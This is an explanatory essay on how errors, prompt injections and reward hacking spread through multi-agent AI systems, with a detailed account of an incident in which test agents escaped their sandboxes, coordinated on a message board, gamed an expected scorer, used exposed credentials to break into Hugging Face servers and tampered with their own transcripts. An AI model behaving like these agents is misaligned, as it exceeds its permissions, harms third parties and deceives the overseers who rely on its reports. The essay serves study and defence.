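Suppose the company uses three agents to process invoices. One reads the scanned invoice, one matches it to an order, and one pays. The reading agent misreads a smudged €1,240 as €12,400 and enters that figure in a form. The matching agent sees only the form, which doesn't show that the figure was hard to read. If the order has no fixed price, the matching agent may approve the figure. The paying agent then receives a figure that two agents seem to have confirmed, although only one of them looked at the invoice.

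How the group is arranged affects how many such errors get through. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five designs on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The groups and the single agents had the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget.

| Design | How it works | Error amplification within runs | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent |
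|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and software joins their answers without comparing them | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate until they agree | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | A lead agent directs the others, who also talk to each other | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | A lead agent hands out the work and checks it | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

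The amplification figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text that agents produced during their runs. The figure of 17.2 therefore does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as single agents. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, so no group could fail even twice as often. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at only about 10% to 30%, and their overall completion rates, which give the last column, imply an even smaller increase. Amplification by itself also did not significantly predict success once they accounted for the groups' overhead and efficiency.

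Checking reduced some kinds of error. With a lead agent, failures to use information from earlier in the task fell to about 8%, from a baseline of between 16% and 25%. But more communication was not always better. The hybrid groups had a coordination failure rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for the centralised ones.

Whether a group beat a single agent depended mostly on the task. In financial analysis, a lead agent and its helpers could study filings, news and operations in parallel, and the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. In planning tasks set in the game Minecraft, every kind of group did worse, and independent agents succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for one agent. A single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every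 agent could already see.

Across all the tasks, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. Adding agents tended to worsen results when one agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. These results apply to a fixed budget, which a group must share among its members, and to models from 2025 or earlier. They suggest that the company could use several agents to investigate a new supplier, but should let one agent match the bank statement, where each step depends on the last.

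### When to believe another agent

An agent that trusts too easily passes on false reports, and one that trusts too little ignores useful ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of each problem.

In the first test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the lies by comparing them, but nobody told it that a scout might be unreliable. Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time when the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

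In the second test, four agents discussed a choice, such as whom to hire, and then voted. The evidence they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' failure does depend on interaction.

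Making agents more suspicious would help in the first test but could hurt in the second. Anthropic points out that people use reputations, courts and peer review to help decide whom to believe, and that agents have no equivalent yet.

Agents may also trust work that is already under way. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, gave agents the record of an unsafe run in progress and told them to continue. Across 20 scenarios and four model set-ups, the agents took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks and in 40% to 95% of inherited runs. When the researchers asked directly for the same harmful result, the rates were 5 to 45 percentage points lower than in the inherited runs.

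An agent that rarely starts harmful behaviour may therefore still continue it. But the researchers used a modified model to write the unsafe records and inserted them by hand. They also tested only one handover at a time, so the results do not show that such behaviour would spread through a whole network on its own.

### Instructions that copy themselves

A self-copying prompt contains instructions to do something and to pass the whole text on. It may enter through an ordinary indirect prompt injection, but the compromised agent then injects it into other agents. For example, a hidden line in an invoice might contain instructions for the company's agent to change a bank account and to repeat the line in every message it sends. The attacker could then reach agents that never read outside mail.

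The simplest model of how errors, attacks and cheating spread between agents comes from the study of epidemics. If each compromised agent reaches $k$ others and compromises each with probability $q$, it compromises $kq$ others on average. If one agent is compromised at the start, the expected number of newly compromised agents in round $n$ is $(kq)^n$, which grows with each round if $kq$ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

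- With $k=5$ and $q=0.3$, $kq$ is 1.5. The first agent compromises 1.5 others on average, those compromise 2.25, and the tenth round adds about 58.
- With $k=5$ and $q=0.15$, $kq$ is 0.75. The tenth round adds about 0.06, and the whole outbreak compromises four agents on average, including the first.

Halving the success rate therefore reduces the damage by much more than half. Even with $kq$ at 1.5, an outbreak that starts with one agent has about a 32% chance of dying out by chance if the contacts are independent, because the first few may all fail to spread it.

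The model assumes that uncompromised agents never run out. If only a share $s$ of the agents are uncompromised, each compromised agent adds $kqs$ others, so an outbreak with $kq=1.5$ stops growing once a third of the network is compromised. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports this pattern in a simulated outbreak, where the average number of new infections per agent fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. A few agents also caused most of the infections. When spreading is that uneven, many outbreaks will die out, but one that reaches a well-connected agent can grow quickly.

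An attack also spreads further the longer an agent stays compromised. If a compromised agent contacts five others a week and nobody notices for two weeks, it makes ten contacts, so even a success rate of 15% gives an average of 1.5 new cases. *AgentWorm* (2026) includes clean-up in its projections. With five contacts per cycle and measured success rates of 84% for one model and 40% for another, each compromised agent compromises 4.2 or 2.0 others per cycle. If operators clean 5% of compromised agents each cycle, about 95% of the network ends up compromised even with the more resistant model. If they clean half, the paper's formula gives about 37%.

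### How well such prompts spread in tests

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether a text could keep spreading between agents by persuasion. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite candidate texts and kept the ones that spread best. In one set of tests, two agents briefly exchanged messages, then lost everything except their files. To spread further, the text had to get into a file and lead the agent to pass it on in its next exchange.

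Agents that saved the text in a file that the harness adds to their main instructions at start-up passed it on in 55% of meetings. Agents that saved it elsewhere passed it on in only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up. The text keeps spreading only if each agent has more than $1/q$ meetings, which would take two meetings each in the first case and six in the second.

Models also differed in how susceptible they were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful texts generally spread less well than harmless ones. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped nearly all the spread, even after the researchers tried to evolve texts that would overcome it.

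Some texts kept spreading after they had lost their original message. One began by promoting American dominance and ended as a note about the agents' dependence on the Linux operating system. An attacker who wants agents to take a particular action therefore needs a text that they copy exactly, and the most successful texts contained instructions to copy them exactly.

Conditions outside the laboratory may be less favourable to an attacker. In a local imitation of Moltbook, the social network for agents, the researchers found no text that spread well by persuasion alone. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts, but none spread very successfully.

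Such results are hard to combine into one estimate of $q$. In their survey of multi-agent security, Yang and colleagues found that "attack success rate" meant different things in different tests. A rate per run is a poor guide to $q$, since one run may contain many attempts to pass a text on. Also, 42 of the 44 evaluations they examined kept the same agents throughout, while real networks may gain new members that an outbreak could compromise.

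### Cheating on a faulty test

Cheating can spread without an attacker. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied coding agents that break the rules to pass an automated test, a form of specification gaming. Vaid ran 17 experiments and fixed the design and main analysis of each beforehand. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The experiments covered six commercial models, but most used GPT-5.6 Luna.

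Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. For example, a test of an adding program might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. Agents were instructed not to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by adding a line that returned 5 for that one sum.

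In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid also put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. In the first round the record was empty, yet 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated. In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

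### One sentence in the instructions

In a follow-up experiment, Vaid traced the rise in cheating (from 7% to 33%) to one sentence in the team instructions, rather than to teamwork itself. The sentence stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, compared with 4 of 68 (6%) agents in teams whose instructions left it out.

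The first-round cheating was therefore a response to the instructions, not to other agents. In another experiment with an empty record, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated and only 2 of 159 in teams of 256 did, so team size also made little difference.

Seeing a cheat had its own effect. Results from two of the experiments make it possible to separate the two influences:

| | Empty record | Accepted cheat in the record |
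|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| With the sentence | 30 of 68 (44%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The comparison is imperfect because the 68 agents in the lower left worked alone, while the others had teammates. Still, the cheat in the record raised cheating by about 75 percentage points without the sentence and 52 with it. Another experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats that agents could see. When they could see none, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents and 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated. When they could see one, 96%, 58% and 86% did.

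### Peer pressure or a useful example

Other agents clearly influenced these results, but the influence may not have been social. In the record, agents could find code that passed a test no honest solution could pass. An agent might copy that code because a teammate's success signals what the group tolerates, which is the explanation Vaid prefers, or just because the code works.

Some results favour the second explanation. All 84 agents copied a cheat when it appeared in the record as a teammate's, but 72 of 84 also copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. In a test on lone agents, an anonymous example raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the example to an accepted teammate made no difference.

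The label results better support the explanation that agents copy a cheat because it was approved. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, but only 68% if the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. They often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Vaid also examined the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for signs that it treated cheating as permitted. The signal was stronger when the cheat had an "accepted" label, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Both explanations are probably partly right, with the working example having the larger effect, because removing all the labels only reduced copying from 81 to 74 of 84 cases.

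Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) still cheated. Every agent in that experiment saw a cheat, so the results do not show how many would have cheated without seeing one.

Agents carried the habit of cheating over to new work mainly within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time otherwise.

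Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But when the record labelled the cheat "accepted", 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the other 191 could choose whether to cheat. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

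Most of the first 11% cannot have copied the planted cheater, because it had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when the record was empty. Some agents may therefore have cheated because they saw honest work failing.

Copying probably explains much of the later rise. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while other agents cheated 2% of the time. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments with labels because, apart from placing the planted cheater, Vaid did not choose which agents would have cheating neighbours. The spread depended heavily on the task. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

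Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all of them used programming problems with one faulty test. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

### Why hard tasks help cheats spread

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed agents example code from small models that had learned in training to trick the software that runs the tests. After seeing ten examples of one kind of trick, Claude Opus 4.7 produced its own version on 84.9% of new tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% and GPT-5.5 on 0.4%. But GPT-5.5 cheated in about 25% of cases after it had failed and received the test results.

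The researchers also derived a threshold much like the one for self-copying prompts. Suppose each agent reads $m$ examples that passed the tests. Let $\theta$ be the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and $u$ the chance that it solves the task honestly when none are. While cheats are rare, their share among passing solutions is multiplied in each generation by

$$\frac{m\theta}{u}.$$

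If $m$ is 5 and $\theta$ is 6%, the factor is 0.5 on an easy task that agents solve 60% of the time and 1.5 on a hard one that they solve 20% of the time. Honest solutions crowd out the cheats on the easy task but are too rare to do so on the hard one. In experiments on hard tasks, cheating grew along some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents even after the original cheater had left. The code comments justifying the trick also became more persuasive.

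### Independent checking

A check adds little if the checker relies on the same information as the agent it is checking. In the invoice example, the matching agent should read the scan as well as the form.

Hu and colleagues found that a separate reviewing agent blocked most cheats. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the tests, so it may help to hide the test results from them. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Asking agents to review their own code reduced cheating for every model tested, but most models still cheated sometimes.

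Vaid's results suggest checking work before other agents can see it, because they can still learn from a cheat that was rejected. Vaid recommends labelling code "accepted" only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading.

### Limits on who talks to whom

With $q$ at 0.3, cutting each agent's contacts, $k$, from five to three lowers $kq$ from 1.5 to 0.9, which is enough to stop sustained growth. In a team of six coding agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues let the first compromised agent message only one other agent, which could message the rest. The texts spread much less than when the first agent could reach everyone, because they often stalled at the second step.

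Separate agents may have connections that nobody intended. Wu and colleagues ran two copies of a common coding agent's software environment in separate containers, which are meant to isolate programs from each other. One container could still read a file from the other over their default network. Turning off network access in the receiving container blocked this and left the agent's local tools working.

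Fewer connections also reduce how much useful information agents share. The groups that had to combine scattered facts would do even worse if their members could not communicate. A lead agent can catch errors, but it communicates with every member of its team, so an attacker who compromises it can reach the most agents directly.

### Varied models

Copies of one model can fail together without influencing each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. In another, agents managing job queues all sent requests so often that one run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. Using different models makes such shared failures less likely.

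Variety among agents could also slow an attack's spread. If half the agents a compromised agent contacts run on a model that never follows the instruction, a $kq$ of 1.5 falls to 0.75. Papadopoulos and colleagues also expect a text to lose its original message more easily in a more varied population, though they did not test this. The diluted text might still spread, as some did in their study.

Choosing which models to use is difficult. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's tests, while the earlier Opus 4.7 copied them readily in Hu and colleagues' tests. Mixing models can also reduce performance. Kim and colleagues found that on web research, mixed teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated scored 2.0 points higher.

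### Cleaning up after an outbreak

Yang and colleagues note that a compromise can survive in memories, files, passwords and newly created agents after its source has gone, and that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention. In some of Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, an agent that had received a warning persuaded a compromised one to remove the text from its own start-up file. The company could have its own agents cleaned up in a similar way, but not its suppliers' agents, and any supplier that misses a copy of the text could send it back.

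## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack as a test of the categories

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. One model's habits, long runs, shared infrastructure and the use of hundreds of agents all contributed, so the case tests whether the categories can separate the causes of a real event.

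The main outside source is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

### What happened

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw could not lead to the secret. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone in its own sandbox.

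| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts the tests after a security investigation. |
| July 8 | An agent with an impossible task leaves a request for help where other agents can read it. Within three hours, 53 agents are posting messages. |
| July 9 | A coordinating agent begins to assign work. |
| July 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. |
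| July 11 | Agents extract confidential data from Hugging Face in the morning and run their own commands on its servers in the afternoon. |
| July 12 | Many agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stop at about 01:30. METR could not establish why. |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents. |

About 1,200 agents used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

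The attack grew out of a false belief about how the agents would be scored. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected an automated scorer to disqualify anyone who had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not included that check, so the shortcut would have earned a perfect score. The agents instead spent days trying to defeat the check they expected. An agent stopped running once it submitted an answer, so it could not then tell the others what had happened.

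### How the agents divided the work

The coordinating agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], had the same impossible task as the agent that started the message board, but a much larger budget. The first agent gave its notes to PHASEONE[big], which then split the problem into projects, such as replacing the target program with an easier one and interfering with the scorer, and assigned them to other agents. Some of those agents delegated parts of the work or recruited volunteers.

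PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. This made it an important organiser, but the group did not depend on it. Other agents were the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack and gave their peers separate parts of the intrusion.

The agents also developed rules for avoiding conflict. An agent could claim a job, ask others to wait or veto a plan. These rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

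A veto did prevent one kind of harm. An agent with access to an email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for private data. It asked the group first, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. The agent that objected had also found the Hugging Face credentials.

### Why they attacked Hugging Face

METR had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools could assign each agent more than one motive. They labeled 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was labeled the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these labels in detail and notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

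Hugging Face, observing the attack from outside, reached a different conclusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an autonomous system of unknown origin operating across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), refers to a single "agent" whose goal was to steal the test solutions. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to such tests, which is consistent with that goal.

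Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, but not the discussions behind them. A defender who sees only the actions may not be able to tell one busy agent from several hundred, or a search for answers from a search for information about a scorer. This matters for the categories because the multi-agent part of the attack was visible mainly to OpenAI.

OpenAI also describes the agents as looking for solutions. It calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled other agents. The word "outlier" is hard to accept because, by OpenAI's own chronology, agents had been leaving each other messages through the same service since May and had taken control of the service by late June.

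### What came from the model

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

When OpenAI reviewed the internal model's training, it found that cheating had sometimes earned a reward. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received full credit, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. During one of the training runs behind the model, agents increasingly probed systems they had no reason to touch. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

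METR could not apply the inheritance test because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and even OpenAI's own researchers could not access it. The training record suggests that the model alone would often have proposed the same actions, so at least part of the failure was probably inherited.

However, the flaw came from agentic training, so it was not inherited from generative AI in the way that an invented bank account is. The model learned to probe its surroundings and contact other agents while it was acting as an agent, with tools and long tasks. A chatbot trained only to write answers would have had no occasion to learn either behavior. The inheritance test may still place the flaw in the model, because it shows where a flaw is and not how it got there.

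In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the harness and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products.

### One agent with an impossible task

The first steps in the attack did not require multiple agents. The agent that started the message board had concluded on its own that its task was impossible and was already exploring parts of the system outside its assignment. This behavior is specification gaming by a single agent over many steps.

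Impossible tasks were a strong influence. No OpenAI model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their share of the test, they therefore came up about 47 times as often as the other tasks.

Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Some of that increase may have occurred because they had more time to find it. Either way, the length of the run affected the risk, and a short test with solvable tasks could have missed the risk.

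Most agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent working alone could have given the first reason but not the second.

### Permissions and shared systems

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they shared a service from which agents could install software. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for it. In May, agents used that login to leave each other messages, without exploiting any security flaw.

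This service became a confused deputy. It could reach the internet and the agents could not, so they got it to make requests for them. Hugging Face's servers were in a similar position. They processed a dataset that the agents had uploaded and used their own access to return confidential data. Neither deputy was a language model, and narrower permissions or better isolation would have helped in both cases. This part of the attack supports the view that agents mostly exploit familiar weaknesses, though the agents also found several previously unknown flaws.

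People also missed a chance to stop it. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and OpenAI's staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop, and it continued until the shared service failed on July 4. OpenAI then removed the shared login and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. Two days after the rebuild, agents had found another way to communicate.

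That failed repair helps separate the causes. The old messages were gone, so they could not have prompted the new ones. But the model had learned to look for such channels, and the service still allowed one. The decision to let the June run continue was a failure of human oversight, which does not fit the three-part account.

### What needed many agents

According to METR, the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest example involves the scorer, which ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. An agent therefore could not observe its own scoring, but it could give up its run so that others could learn from it. One such attempt revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

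METR is more cautious about the other milestones. It could not judge how hard they were without further experiments, or tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By July 13, the agents had still not found a general way past the scorer they imagined.

Agents also risked their own tasks in other experiments, and some of these experiments appear to have crashed the agents' runs. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left, or argued that an agent that had already seen the secret would fail anyway. One agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run. It agreed, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". It therefore thought it had little to lose, which makes its choice less selfless. It was wrong about its prospects, since the secret it had seen would have passed.

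These sacrifices give a mixed result on the multi-agent test. If one agent had all 1,200 tasks, it might well give up one of them to learn how to pass the rest, so the behaviour could remain. If the agents had no link to each other, the behaviour would disappear, because no agent would benefit from the sacrifice. Collusion and combined permissions gave the same two results. In this case, OpenAI relied on the agents to stay separate.

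The link also changed who took part. Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, METR found that participation on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90% after an agent confirmed that it could extract files from Hugging Face. This resembles the experiments in which coding agents copied a cheat once they had seen it work, but METR did not control what each agent saw, so some may have joined because of the new opportunity rather than because others were joining.

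### One flaw in many copies

A sceptic could say that the group explains little. On this view, OpenAI trained one model to cheat and then ran it thousands of times, so thousands of instances cheated, and the message board only connected them.

Copies of one model, facing the same problem, kept arriving at the same ideas without any contact. Agents started two message boards on July 8, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart. The agents' willingness to help each other may also have come from training, since OpenAI had rewarded collaboration.

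But connecting many copies of an agent can turn a weak tendency into a near certainty, even when running the same number in isolation would not. Suppose a break-in requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. A lone agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one makes all three is about 0.12%. If the agents share every discovery, each discovery has to be made only once, and the group's chance of success rises above 99.99%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that discoveries are independent.

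The record of the attack looks more like the second case. One agent found the credentials and later found a way to extract files. Another reproduced the method for the group, and a third was the first to run commands on the servers. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face found that most of the 17,600 actions failed.

An experiment could separate the two readings by varying the model and the link:

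| Agents given impossible tasks | Expected result if the model's flaw is enough | Expected result if interaction matters |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no link | Agents attack outsiders about as often as before | Attacks are rare or stop early |
| Same model, message board | Little change from the isolated agents | Attacks are more frequent and go further |
| Other models, same message board | Few agents join | Many agents join |

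The existing evidence covers only part of this table. One case relevant to the first row is from May, when an agent in a training run used an exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file. This suggests an agent acting alone may use someone else's credential, but what this agent did falls far short of breaking into production servers.

For the third row, GPT-5.6 Sol agents did join, and one of them ran code on a Hugging Face server. Their 5% share is hard to interpret without the number of agents that ran on each model. On July 19, agents running on another internal model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain control of the shared service. This suggests the problem could pass to a different model, though all three models came from OpenAI and may share tendencies from training.

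Both readings are probably partly right. The model's training explains why so many agents were willing to cheat, and the link explains how far they got. The readings also imply different fixes. Retraining the model would leave the channel open to the next model with similar tendencies, and closing one channel had already failed in early July.

METR has argued that a full investigation needs more than transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR asked for, including the ability to rerun the models, search their training data and, ideally, remove parts of that data to see what changes. With that access, researchers could carry out most of the experiment above.

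### How far the investigation can be trusted

The investigators had much less access than that. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and answered seven questions within a scope that OpenAI had agreed to. OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material came from July 7 or later. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and what happened on July 19. The only detailed evidence on those points comes from OpenAI.

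OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. One noted redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the internal model, which readers would need to know to judge how much of the failure was inherited. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

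The transcripts were a stronger part of the evidence. The investigators had about 1,300, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. But some agents had tampered with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked results. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR warns that the summaries may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. That bias would favour the multi-agent explanation in particular. It is less likely to affect the message counts and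 the spread of the attack than the stories of leaders, recruits and sacrifices, which people would have to check against the original transcripts.
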